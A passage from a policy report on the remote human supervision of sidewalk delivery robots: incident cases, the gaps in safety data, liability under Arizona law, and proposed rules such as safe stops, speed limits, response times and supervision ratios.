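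The bus company alleged that the robot left before the police arrived. Starship said its data showed somebody or something had moved the robot to a safe spot beside the road, where it stayed for several minutes. The robot in Arizona drove away, almost into the path of a car. A remote supervisor ought to be able to stop a robot from leaving the scene, even if they could not prevent the collision. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency services and directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

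A train destroyed a stationary Coco robot in Miami in January 2026. Coco blamed a hardware failure, which may have left the supervisor with no way to move the robot. The company said that the robot was not making a delivery at the time (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026)). Coco's robots had been crossing the same tracks several times a day, according to a company statement quoted in Briefly's *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive*. The estimate that the robot was stuck for 15 minutes comes from a single witness, though several outlets repeat it, including FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026). Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, asked the NTSB for information about the collision because he could imagine a far more severe one.

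Anyone who dragged the robot clear would have had to step onto a railway. Alexander (2022), in *Robots Among Us*, had warned that people might risk their own safety to help a robot stuck on light rail tracks. Graduate students in San José, California, had watched bystanders help stranded robots, including a construction worker who went out of his way to free one caught in wires.

### The five questions side by side

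The table gives the best available answers, with the two Chicago crashes in separate rows.

| Case | Was anyone watching? | Could they see the danger? | Was there time? | What did the supervisor do? | Would a person nearby have done better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood police tape, 2022 | Yes, and driving | Saw the tape, but perhaps not who lifted it | Yes | Caused the intrusion | Probably |
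| Arizona State University, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not for the impact, perhaps for the second approach | Unknown | Perhaps for the second approach |
| West Hollywood scooter, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Probably |
| Austin school bus, 2026 | Yes, once the car asked | Unknown | Yes | Gave the wrong answer | Probably |
| Miami train, 2026 | Yes, according to Coco | Unknown | Yes, by the witness's account | Did not prevent the collision | Probably, at some personal risk |
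| Chicago shelter, Serve, 2026 | Unknown | Glass hard to see on video | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
| Chicago shelter, Coco, 2026 | Yes | Apparently missed the glass | Probably | Chose the route through the shelter | Probably |
| Tallinn bus, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly |

The last column describes a favorable case, in which the person nearby is attentive and can stop the robot. A real escort may be looking elsewhere, as the safety driver inside the car in Tempe was.

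Some incident records don't show whether nobody was watching the robot or a supervisor was watching and failed to notice the problem. In most of these cases, the company blamed the robot's software or sensors. When companies blamed a supervisor, they said what the supervisor had done. A company that sells autonomy may find it less damaging to admit that an employee made a mistake than to admit that an employee was watching and missed the software's mistake.

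Starship told the police in Arizona that 19 robots were out on the day of the injury, but the police report does not record how many people were supervising them. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether an incident reflects one person's carelessness or too many robots per supervisor.

### Pilots, complaints and a petition

Measuring how often robots cause trouble requires counting incidents and comparing the total with the number of robots, trips or hours of operation, because individual cases cannot show a rate.

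Alexander's study of a pilot in San José in autumn 2021 does this on a very small scale. Graduate students followed Kiwibot delivery robots for 12 hours on downtown sidewalks and in a shopping mall, staying far enough behind to avoid influencing people's behaviour. The robots hit nobody but had close calls with pedestrians, dogs, cyclists and cars. With no collisions in 12 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one every four hours (3 ÷ 12), by the calculation used earlier for Monarch's tractors.

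In the study's nine hours of observation, robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, an average of one problem every 45 minutes. Bystanders got the robot moving again each time. This help may never appear in a company's records, because a robot that a stranger has already helped does not need a field crew. Serve's robots also display a request on their screens for passers-by to push crossing buttons that the robots cannot press, according to the Los Angeles Times.

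Trevor Thomas, who manages Santa Monica's programme, says complaints about robots are "pretty infrequent" and come from people whom a robot has treated "brusquely" on the sidewalk. Coco, the only operator there, has 50 to 100 robots, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*. In Chicago, where Coco and Serve have about 100 robots, a petition to suspend them had about 4,400 signatures by June 2026, according to the news site MyJoyOnline.

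The two fleets are roughly the same size, so the number of robots does not explain the difference. The figures also count different things, complaints in one city and petition signatures in Chicago. A complaint usually concerns something that happened to the person making it, and that person has to know where to send it. Chicago only added a robot category to 311, its line for residents' complaints, in December 2025. Anyone who dislikes the idea of sidewalk robots can sign a petition, even without having encountered one. Chicago has about 2.7 million residents, so even if all the signatories live in the city, they are only about one in 600 residents.

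Accidents do not seem to have driven most of the opposition in Chicago. The petition had over 800 signatures in autumn 2025 (CBS News, *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*) and about 3,500 by February 2026 (CBS News, *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority*). It gained about three times as many signatures in the months before the bus-shelter crashes as it did between February and June, a period that includes the crashes. The organiser himself complained that his family had to get out of a robot's way on the sidewalk. Better supervision might prevent crashes without satisfying people who object to sharing the sidewalk with robots at all.

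Surveys in the two cities with pilots also produced opposite results, though neither measured how safe the robots are. In San José, more than 80 percent of the 82 people students surveyed felt safe or very safe around delivery robots. In Chicago, city council member Daniel La Spata asked whether the pilot should expand in his ward, and nearly 84 percent of more than 750 responses strongly opposed sharing the sidewalks with robots. The students approached people in the street, many of whom had not yet seen a delivery robot in person, while La Spata heard from people who chose to reply after robots had operated in parts of the city for over a year.

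Chicago's evaluation of its pilot, which ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it, may eventually provide better evidence. The city says the pilot is meant to assess whether robots can safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing people on the sidewalk. To assess this, the city will need to know how far the robots travelled and how many car trips they replaced, as well as how many people complained.

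### What company safety figures count

Serve says it made over 17,000 deliveries in Glendale, California, in a little over a year, and that over 99 percent of its deliveries go off "without a hitch" (CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*). If that percentage applies to Glendale, up to about 170 deliveries there had a hitch. The company does not define "hitch", which could mean that the food arrived late, that a field crew had to rescue the robot, or that the robot hit someone.

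A delivery rate also does not capture problems that leave the delivery unaffected. A robot can make a wheelchair user turn back and still bring the food on time. Glendale council member Ardy Kassakhian says he has seen a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person, as well as broken-down robots blocking the sidewalk. His colleague Ara Najarian says the robots are "not causing accidents". Both may be right, because a stand-off is not an accident, and it might not count as a hitch either.

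Coco reports its record by distance. After the crash in Chicago, Hansen said it was the first time in more than a million miles of deliveries that one of the company's robots had collided with "a structure like this". This figure is more informative than a percentage of successful deliveries, but it doesn't cover collisions with people or the loss of the robot in Miami two months earlier. It also doesn't show how many collisions with structures the supervisors prevented.

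Some events don't fit any of these measures. At the end of August 2026, a group of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk after what the company called a deployment error, which made several robots change route at once as they left their station. The public found out because a woman out running filmed them, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). On a quieter street, a similar blockage might have cleared without anyone recording it.

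### Why nobody can count the harms that supervisors prevented

When a supervisor makes a bad decision, a smashed bus shelter may end up on the news. When a supervisor stops a robot before it reaches a child, the child walks on and probably nobody outside the company hears about it. The public record therefore makes supervisors look worse than they are, and the bias could be large:

harms that occur = dangerous situations × (1 − share that supervisors resolve)

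Suppose a city has two collisions in a year. Supervisors may have faced four dangerous situations and resolved half of them, or faced 200 and resolved 99 percent. The public would see two collisions either way, but supervisors would have prevented only two collisions in the first case and 198 in the second.

Only the companies could supply the missing numbers. In February 2026, US senator Ed Markey asked seven makers of driverless cars how often their remote staff intervened, and all seven declined to say, according to his office. They may have commercial reasons, since a high rate would suggest immature software and a low one could lead regulators to ask whether the supervisors were paying attention.

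A count of interventions would overstate what supervisors prevented. If a supervisor presses stop just as the robot is about to brake by itself, the intervention changes nothing. A company could estimate how many interventions changed the outcome by replaying each recorded one in a simulation without the supervisor's command. The result would depend on how realistically the simulated pedestrian behaved, and an outsider would need the company's data to check it.

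Exposure, meaning the hours, miles or road crossings during which something could go wrong, is also mostly unpublished. The research firm Transforma Insights estimates that there were 28,000 automated urban delivery vehicles worldwide in 2025, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. If each made ten road crossings a day, they would make about 100 million a year, and incidents reported in the news would involve a tiny fraction of those crossings. But ten a day is a guess, and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

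Even serious injuries may become public only because someone sues. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes the Arizona State University case almost three years after it happened. It also describes a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot hit him and who plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company. Engadget reports that a New Jersey man broke his shoulder and injured his head when a robot hit his bike. People with minor injuries have much less reason to sue.

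Even with better records, a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful, because companies send supervisors where the danger is greatest. Serve, for example, still required a supervisor at intersections when the Waymo car hit its robot in 2024. Robots probably have more collisions per minute at intersections than on quiet sidewalks, so they would also have more per minute under human control, even if supervisors prevented most of the collisions that would otherwise occur.

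A fair comparison would cover the same crossings with and without a supervisor. A company whose robots can already cross by themselves could assign supervisors to crossings at random and count the near misses in each group. Collisions are too rare to count within a few months, but the robots' cameras would record near misses. An outside researcher would have to classify the recordings without knowing which robots had a supervisor, since the company would benefit from finding that it needs fewer supervisors.

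## Who answers when supervision fails?

When a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, the responsible party could be the remote supervisor, the company that runs the robot, or a contractor that employs the supervisor. Arizona's law holds the company responsible, but only for traffic offences. Critics of human oversight worry that in practice the nearest person takes the blame for the machine's failures, or that the person's presence makes an unsafe machine look safe.

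### Arizona's liability clause

Under Arizona State Legislature's *28-1223. Operator*, the business that runs a delivery robot is its operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic laws". If the robot blocks a crosswalk, the police can hold the company responsible without finding out which employee had the video open. But an agent of the company who "controls" the robot outside the scope of their job becomes the operator instead.

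The word "solely" leaves compensation to ordinary injury law. An injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm, according to JSH's *Reference Guide to Arizona Law* (2025). An employer is also liable for the foreseeable acts of an employee who is doing the employer's business within the scope of the job, according to USLAW NETWORK's *State of Arizona Transportation and Logistics Law Compendium* (2021). An injured pedestrian can therefore make the company pay by proving that its supervisor was careless. They can also try to prove that the company itself was careless, for example by assigning too many robots to one supervisor.

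A company might try to block both claims by citing Arizona State Legislature's *28-1222. Applicability of laws to personal delivery devices*, under which only the state's robot rules and consistent local regulations govern the operation of a delivery robot. Read broadly, that would exclude a general duty of care. The argument is probably weak, because the 2020 bill also required at least $100,000 of liability insurance, according to Vote Smart, and that insurance would have little purpose if nobody could bring the claims it covers.

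### A missed alert

Suppose a supervisor in Phoenix is guiding one robot around a fence when a second robot stops in a crosswalk and sends an alert. The supervisor doesn't open the alert for two minutes. Meanwhile a cyclist swerves around the second robot and falls.

Under traffic law, the company is the operator of the second robot. The exception does not apply because the supervisor was not controlling that robot and helping the first one was part of the job.

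The cyclist's claim for compensation is harder. A supervisor who was busy with another robot may have acted reasonably, and then the company has no careless employee to answer for. The cyclist would have to show that the company's staffing was unreasonable, and the operator section sets no supervision ratio to compare it with. The cyclist must also show that a prompt answer would have prevented the fall. If the cyclist reached the robot ten seconds after it stopped, and a supervisor would have needed half a minute to understand the scene, even an idle supervisor would have been too late.

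Nearly all the evidence is in the company's logs, which may show when the alert arrived, when somebody opened it and how many other robots that person was supervising. Assigning more robots to each supervisor gives the supervisor a better excuse for missing an alert and strengthens the case against the company.

### A wrong command

Suppose instead that the supervisor opens the alert at once and orders the robot to reverse, and it hits a pedestrian behind it. The company remains the operator. The exception could matter here because the supervisor is controlling the robot, but a supervisor who gives a bad command is still doing their job. As the employer, the company will probably have to pay if the command was careless.

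The company could argue that it had forbidden the command, so the supervisor was acting outside the scope of the job. Coco, for example, now tells its supervisors never to take a robot through a bus shelter. A court would be unlikely to accept this argument if a supervisor took that route to save time on a delivery, since deliveries are the company's business. The argument would be much stronger if the supervisor had used the robot to chase a friend down the street. Even then, as USLAW NETWORK notes, an Arizona employer may be liable if it entrusted the employee with a "dangerous instrumentality". A 35-kilogram robot at walking pace may not qualify, but a heavier and faster one might.

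In the Arizona State University case, Starship could be liable whether its supervisor failed to intervene or steered the robot into the parking attendant. The attendant may still benefit from suing the supervisor too, because one way to hold an employer liable is to prove that its employee was careless.

### When a contractor employs the supervisor

Some robot companies hire a contractor to supervise their robots, which adds a second employer. In deciding which employer must pay, Arizona courts look at which one had "control of the details of the particular work being done" when the injury happened, according to USLAW NETWORK. If the robot company designed the screen and wrote the procedures, while the contractor set the shifts and disciplined the staff, each could plausibly argue that the other had control.

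The outsourcing firm TaskUs advertises its remote supervisors in *Saving Dinner from the Last-Mile Robot Delivery Chaos*. The page opens with three results: supervisors were on duty 95 percent of the time, against a target of 87.5 percent, late deliveries fell by more than four minutes on average, and the robots' travel speed improved by 6 percent month over month. TaskUs promises "safe sidewalks" in the subtitle, but none of these figures measures safety, though the firm may well count collisions too. If a supervisor working to targets like these hurries a robot off a curb, whoever chose the targets is partly at fault.

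### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the person nearest to an automated system is wrongly blamed for its failure, despite having had only limited control. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

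One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with a clogged pipe. Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot returned control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor on other planes. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish objects to accounts that focus on those mistakes and leave designers and managers in the background.

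She does not think this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the case, and the technicians had had no way to see the fault themselves.

The Tempe crash is a closer parallel to robot supervision. Within days, the police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber, although the NTSB later blamed both the company and the driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had working brakes and probably enough time to use them if she had been watching. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly,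 and she was the only one a criminal court punished.

Delivery robots fit the pattern less well. Passers-by see a company's robot and not its supervisor, and Arizona's clause directs the police to the company. Companies have also tended to blame their own software or sensors. The clearest exception is the Hollywood police scene, after which Serve blamed human error and its chief executive wanted to rely more on AI. That response is close to what Elish describes because it treats the person as the unreliable part.

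She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so a clause like Arizona's does not refute her. A company can pay the fine and compensation and then dismiss the supervisor, and the public would probably never hear of it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in such systems are often outside the human's control, so legislators should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement allows the person to do.

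### Does a supervisor make a bad robot look safe?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies, many of them about software that helps officials make decisions, such as whom to release before trial. He found that, according to most research, people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also do harm by reassuring the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use and by shifting blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who work with it.

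Green's most vivid case is from Detroit, where the police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software falsely matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thought the people who had decided to use the software deserved more of the blame than the detectives.

He thinks much of his analysis also applies outside government, and the point about reassurance seems to apply to sidewalk robots. Arlington County still tells residents that humans monitor the robots, years after Virginia repealed the duty to monitor them. After a train destroyed one of its robots in Miami, Coco mentioned its "human safety pilots". People reassured by such statements may overestimate what the supervisor can do.

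It is less clear that supervision persuades legislators to accept the robots. Virginia abolished its duty to monitor in the same act that raised the weight limit tenfold, which would be strange if legislators had thought the robots safe mainly because of the supervisor.

The supervisor's task is also often easier than the official's. A judge cannot directly check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, but a supervisor whose robot has stopped at a fence can look at the fence. Green's criticism therefore applies more strongly when a company claims that supervisors will catch a moving robot's mistakes than when supervisors only help robots that have already stopped.

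He proposes a two-step process to replace human oversight as a general remedy. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works. It would then submit that justification for public review and approval. A city could ask the same of a robot company that cites its supervisors as a reason to grant a permit.

### A person without a defined role

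Combining people and machines in one system creates new ways to fail, such as a confusing screen or a bungled handover. Legislators often assume that such a system must have the strengths of both, since machines are good at repetitive work and people at unusual situations. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that lawmakers rarely specify what the human is for, and they distinguish nine possible roles. These include correcting errors, acting as a backstop when the system breaks down, taking responsibility, and serving as a mere "stand-in" to show that somebody has done something about the risk.

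Arizona requires a human who "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control", which could describe several kinds of supervisor. An on-call supervisor can reasonably help a robot that has stopped, but is poorly placed to correct errors while it moves, because nobody is watching. The clause also allows a person with video but no controls, who would be a supervisor in little more than name.

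This criticism applies more directly to sidewalk robots than the other two do, because making the company liable does not define the supervisor's job. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to define the job well, but only to prevent problems that lead to claims, and a wheelchair user who turns back at a blocked ramp is unlikely to sue.

Crootof and colleagues also warn that liability can distort design. A carmaker may have a reason to return control to the driver just before a crash, so that the driver bears the blame. US regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact, though this does not prove that Tesla intended it. A delivery company in Arizona would gain little from such a handover, because it is the operator both before and after and usually has to pay for its employee's carelessness. It could have more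 to gain if a contractor employed the supervisor and had agreed to cover the cost of the supervisor's mistakes.

They accept that a human can fairly bear responsibility if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. The supervisor at the Hollywood police tape had the power and the time, but perhaps not the information. In the missed-alert example, the supervisor had no time for the second robot.

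### What a supervision duty can secure

It may be worth requiring a supervisor even if they cannot prevent a collision, because someone has to deal with the aftermath. People need to know whom to call, the police need a company to hold responsible, and someone has to free a stuck robot.

City leaders in Glendale, California, at first did not know which companies owned the robots on their sidewalks, according to iDNES.cz's *Budoucnost rozvozu*. Arizona avoids that problem by requiring each robot to carry its owner's name, contact information and a unique number, according to Justia's *28-1226. Equipment* (2023). A police officer can use the number to tell the company which robot to stop, and an injured person can find out whom to claim compensation from.

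But these benefits come from the label, and a state could require a label without requiring a supervisor. The supervisor matters when somebody calls, because without one the caller might reach voicemail while the robot kept blocking the ramp.

Some companies do much more than Arizona's clause requires. Waymo has a specially trained team in the United States that responds to collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Robot wranglers went out in January 2026 when a Waymo car collided with a delivery robot in downtown Los Angeles, the Los Angeles Times reports. Arizona's operator section does not require a field crew, or even someone to answer the phone. A contact is useful only if the company acts on the call in time, which Coco apparently failed to do in Miami. The defence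 is therefore a better argument for a duty to answer and send help than for a duty to have someone able to watch.

### Supervisors in another country

About half of Waymo's remote assistants are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios. Waymo was the only one of the seven driverless-car companies questioned by Senator Ed Markey to use overseas staff, and a substantial share of its remote workforce has no US driving licence, School Bus Fleet reports.

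Sims reports in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that Markey called the use of foreign workers "completely unacceptable" at a Senate hearing. In a letter to the companies, he warned that hostile actors might more easily seize a control centre abroad and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles (MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026)). Waymo says that its assistants only give advice and never directly control the car. If so, an intruder could not steer it, but could still give it dangerous answers. Assistants in the United States can also make honest mistakes, as the one who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan.

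Kiwi Campus's sidewalk delivery robots at the University of California, Berkeley, also had overseas supervisors. Workers in Colombia operated them for $2 an hour, according to The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery*.

Distance adds less delay than one might expect. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and Manila is roughly 11,200 kilometres from San Francisco:

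2 × 11,200 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 0.11 seconds for the video and the command together

Real cables take a longer route, and network equipment adds more delay. But a robot at 3 miles per hour moves only 15 centimetres in 0.11 seconds. At 13 miles per hour it moves about 65 centimetres in that time, compared with 58 metres if the supervisor needs ten extra seconds to understand the scene.

The supervisor's location matters more after an accident. An Arizona court can order a company in Phoenix to pay, but would find it harder to make a witness in Manila testify about what was on the screen. Under Arizona's exception, a supervisor who misuses a robot outside the scope of the job replaces the company as the operator under traffic law. If that supervisor is abroad, the Arizona police have little prospect of reaching them.

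Working conditions are also hard to check from a distance. *Navigating the Last Mile*, a study based on industry interviews, notes that little is known about what operating these robots is like in practice. Low pay does not prove that a supervisor is careless or badly trained, but a state that sets no training standard cannot tell a well-run centre from a bad one, whether the centre is abroad or in the next town.

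### Inspecting the control room

Arizona's operator section does not require the company to record who was supervising which robot, and it gives no official the power to inspect the control room. The police can seek a warrant, and an injured person who sues can ask the court to make the company disclose its logs. These steps are usually taken only after someone has been hurt, and they are harder if the control room is in another country.

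Companies have not voluntarily disclosed enough about remote supervision, even for driverless cars. In his letter to the federal road safety regulator, Markey (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators". According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, he asked the regulator to investigate and planned a bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location, qualifications and latency and require companies to report on them. These proposals concern cars, so they may not reveal how delivery companies supervise their robots.

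It is unclear whether any US authority has penalised a delivery-robot company for absent or inadequate supervision. Arizona might be able to, because its law exempts a delivery robot from being classed as a vehicle only if the company operating it follows the state's robot rules. If nobody was capable of monitoring the robot, a prosecutor could argue that it was an unregistered vehicle on a sidewalk, but would need to prove what was happening in the control room at the time.

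Restricting the robots themselves is easier, because no one has to establish what a supervisor was doing. Toronto has barred them from its sidewalks since 2021, and Chicago has banned them from two parts of the city, according to iDNES.cz. The University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship's robots after a student who uses a wheelchair reported that one had partly blocked a curb ramp, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. The university let the tests resume after Starship changed its software. That may have been the right remedy, but it gave the company no particular reason to improve its supervision.

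## Which rules would make supervision more effective?

A rule gives a company a reason to improve its supervision only if someone can check that the company follows it. The table compares seven rules by the failure each addresses, how a regulator could check compliance, and the main drawback. Most already exist in part for delivery robots or farm machines.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | How to check it | Main cost |
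|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stop that needs no human | Lost connection or absent supervisor | Cut the connection and measure the stop | Needless stops |
| Limits on weight, power and speed | Collisions that nobody prevented | Scales and a speed gun | Slower work, smaller loads |
| Maximum response time | Stuck robots that block or endanger people | Call the number on the robot and time the response | Spare supervisors and field crews |
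| Supervision ratio tied to assistance rates | Overloaded supervisors | Call and staffing records | Idle staff on quiet days |
| Logs of every alert and intervention | Problems that only the company can see | Compare them with complaints and police reports | Staff to review them |
| Drills with staged failures | Supervisors who have stopped watching | Run them unannounced | Interrupted work |
| Escorts withdrawn in stages | Robots that work alone too soon | Count near misses at each stage | One wage per robot at first |

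### A stop that needs no human

An inspector can test a robot's safe stop in a few minutes. They switch off its modem while it is moving and measure how far it travels before stopping. Then, with the supervisor's screen off, they put a dummy in the robot's path to see whether it stops. The result does not depend on how good the supervisor on duty is.

The rule also has to cover where the robot stops. A robot halfway across a 12-metre road at 3 miles per hour needs 4.5 seconds to reach the far curb. If the law made it halt as soon as it lost its connection, it would stand in traffic, so it should finish crossing when the way is clear. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) forbids robots to wait at sidewalk corners, crosswalks, curb ramps and bus stops. The city wrote this list to control idle robots, but engineers could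 also mark these places on a robot's map as places to avoid when making a safe stop.

### Cal/OSHA's light machines

If the software and the supervisor both miss somebody, the severity of the injury depends largely on how hard the machine hits them. In 2024 Cal/OSHA proposed starting with autonomous farm machines that could do little damage because they would weigh less than 500 pounds (227 kilograms), have less than 20 horsepower and travel no faster than 2 miles per hour. Cameras and contact bumpers would each be able to stop the machine independently. California has not adopted the proposal.

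The energy of a moving machine shows why speed matters so much:

E = ½ × m × v²

Here E is the energy in joules, m the mass in kilograms and v the speed in metres per second. The table applies the formula to Cal/OSHA's limits and to two cities' limits for delivery robots. The second city's limits come from the City of West Hollywood's *Request for Application Personal Delivery Devices Pilot Program* (2022).

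| Limits | Weight | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal/OSHA's proposal | 500 lb | 2 mph | 91 joules |
| Los Angeles, on sidewalks | 100 lb | 5 mph | 113 joules |
| West Hollywood, 2022 | 220 lb | 10 mph | 997 joules |

A robot at West Hollywood's limits weighs less than half as much as Cal/OSHA's machine but has 11 times the kinetic energy. Low speed also makes the bumper useful. With the moderate braking assumed in the earlier stopping distances, a machine stops about 20 centimetres after the brakes engage at 2 miles per hour, compared with five metres at 10 miles per hour.

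There are dangers besides the energy of a collision. A 227-kilogram machine can pin somebody against a post at any speed, and a mower blade can injure a person without the machine running into them. The power limit probably reduces the danger from the blade more than the danger from a collision, because the wheels of such a light machine would slip long before they could use 20 horsepower at 2 miles per hour.

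According to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*, the agency called these machines the "best way to collect data" on how anti-collision technology works around people. Their two stopping devices could provide that data. If the bumper touches a worker the cameras did not register, the machine can record the contact as a missed detection. Monarch's trial lacked a count of missed detections. A missed detection on a heavy tractor could kill a worker, while on a light, slow machine it would more often cause a bruise.

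The count would still omit people who stepped aside before the bumper reached them. The result also would not apply directly to a large tractor, which must detect people from further away to stop in time.

More basically, manufacturers object that hardly any useful machine fits the limits. *Flash Report* compares the limits with an ordinary consumer ride-on mower, which has 13 to 24 horsepower and weighs 300 to 700 pounds. Commercial mowers travel at 8 to 12 miles per hour. Monarch's tractor has 40 horsepower, according to Cal/OSHA's *Division Evaluation of Petition No. 596* (2022), so Monarch, whose trial left the gap in the evidence, could not use its own tractor to fill it. This objection is serious if the limits are permanent. It is weaker if they are only a first stage, though few companies would build a special machine just to collect data unless they knew what the second stage allowed.

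The limits also don't prevent robots from blocking sidewalks and curb ramps. A stopped robot has no kinetic energy but can still be in the way. The Coco robots that blocked a Chicago sidewalk in August 2026 would still have blocked it at half the weight.

### How soon somebody must come

A time limit is the useful rule when a robot blocks a ramp. Los Angeles gives companies two hours to deal with a broken-down or badly parked robot. The two hours start when the city notifies the company, and the robot may already have been in the way for an hour by then. Companies must also have a staffed operations centre in the city and a contact person available at all hours for emergency removals.

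West Hollywood's 2022 terms set a maximum response time of 25 minutes after an "incident". They do not define a response or an incident, so a company might argue that answering the telephone is a response. By the witness's account, the Coco robot in Miami had been on the railway for about 15 minutes when the train hit it, so neither city's time limit would have run out.

A better rule would measure response time from the moment the robot stops, which the robot can record, and set the time limit according to its location. A robot stopped on a crossing or a railway might need a remote response within 30 seconds and a person on site within a few minutes. One at the edge of a wide sidewalk could wait half an hour without harming anyone.

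Glendale, California, debated whether to pause or regulate delivery robots in 2026. LAist's *Delivery bots* reports that the council only asked staff to draft two proposals, one for a pause and one for regulations and fees, although Restaurant Business reported in spring that the council had approved a moratorium. In July, staff recommended a one-year pilot with 25 robots per company in a limited area. The council voted three to two for a citywide pilot instead, according to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*.

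In September, the council approved a pilot that allows two companies to run 30 robots each after they sign agreements that the city can cancel with 30 days' notice. Butcher reports that council member Elen Asatryan, who says she loves the robots, urged shorter time limits for responding to breakdowns. The mayor and one colleague voted against the pilot.

Asatryan's request would cost more in a citywide pilot than in a small zone. If a field worker averages 15 miles per hour on a grid of streets, they can drive 2.5 miles in ten minutes and so cover about 12.5 square miles around their starting point. Glendale has 30 square miles, so it would need at least three workers on duty. If workers had 25 minutes, one could cover the city.

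If each field worker costs $24 an hour for a 12-hour day, the two extra workers add $576 a day. For a fleet of 60 robots that each make ten deliveries a day, that is 96 cents per delivery. But Serve told the council that it had made 20,000 deliveries in Glendale since January 2025, or about 36 a day. At that volume, the extra workers would add $16 to each delivery. A busy fleet in a small area can therefore afford a short time limit, but the same limit could end a service that makes few deliveries.

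### A ratio that changes with the robots

Los Angeles asks companies for the names and locations of all their remote supervisors, their training materials, and proof that each supervisor has a training certificate. That is more than the state laws require. The city also caps a company's fleet at 75 robots in the area of each neighbourhood council, an advisory body for a district, and normally lets a company use three such areas. But it doesn't limit how many robots one person can supervise, so a company could assign all 225 to a single trained supervisor.

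A fixed ratio, like the limit of three vehicles at Eiheiji in Japan, is easy to check but takes no account of how often the robots need help. A legislator could instead limit how busy a supervisor may be and let the ratio follow:

N = u × T ÷ s

N is the number of robots one supervisor may supervise. T is the average time between one robot's calls for help, and s is the average time a call takes, including the time to understand the scene. u is the largest share of working time the supervisor may spend on calls.

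If each robot calls every 30 minutes, each call takes one minute and u is 50 percent, a supervisor may have 15 robots. If better software lengthens the time between calls to two hours, the limit rises to 60 without a new law. If the robots still call every 30 minutes but each call takes 3.7 minutes, as it might when the supervisor has to make sense of an unfamiliar street, the limit falls to four.

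A limit based on average call volume would be too high on the worst days. If calls triple in a storm, the limit drops from 15 robots per supervisor to five, and the company must find more supervisors or take two-thirds of its robots off the street. A sensible rule would require one or the other whenever the queue of calls exceeded a set length. A rule like this was needed for Waymo's cars in San Francisco when the traffic signals went out.

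A worse problem with the formula is that a company can raise its permitted ratio by making its robots call for help less often, and the easiest way to do this is to make them less cautious. The regulator should also count the times when a robot needed help and did not call, including physical rescues, blocked ramps reported by residents and sudden stops close to a person. If these incidents increase as calls fall, the software has not improved.

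For supervisors who are supposed to watch moving robots, the rule would need a much lower u or a separate limit on the number of video feeds.

### Logs that somebody outside the company can check

This kind of ratio depends on records. For each alert, a useful log would show when and where the robot stopped, when someone opened the alert, how many robots that person was supervising, what command they gave and what happened next. It would also show lost connections and interventions that no alert had prompted.

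Cities require less information. Los Angeles requires companies to report the number, route and duration of deliveries, along with collisions, vandalism and hacking, but its list does not include alerts or interventions. West Hollywood's terms require monthly reports but do not specify their contents.

Chicago approved its delivery robot pilot in 2022 with two-year, non-renewable permits, and it limits the robots to zones set out in the permit rules, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. Coco received its licence in November 2024 and Serve started in September 2025, CBS News reports. By May 2026 the city had banned further expansion, according to the Los Angeles Times.

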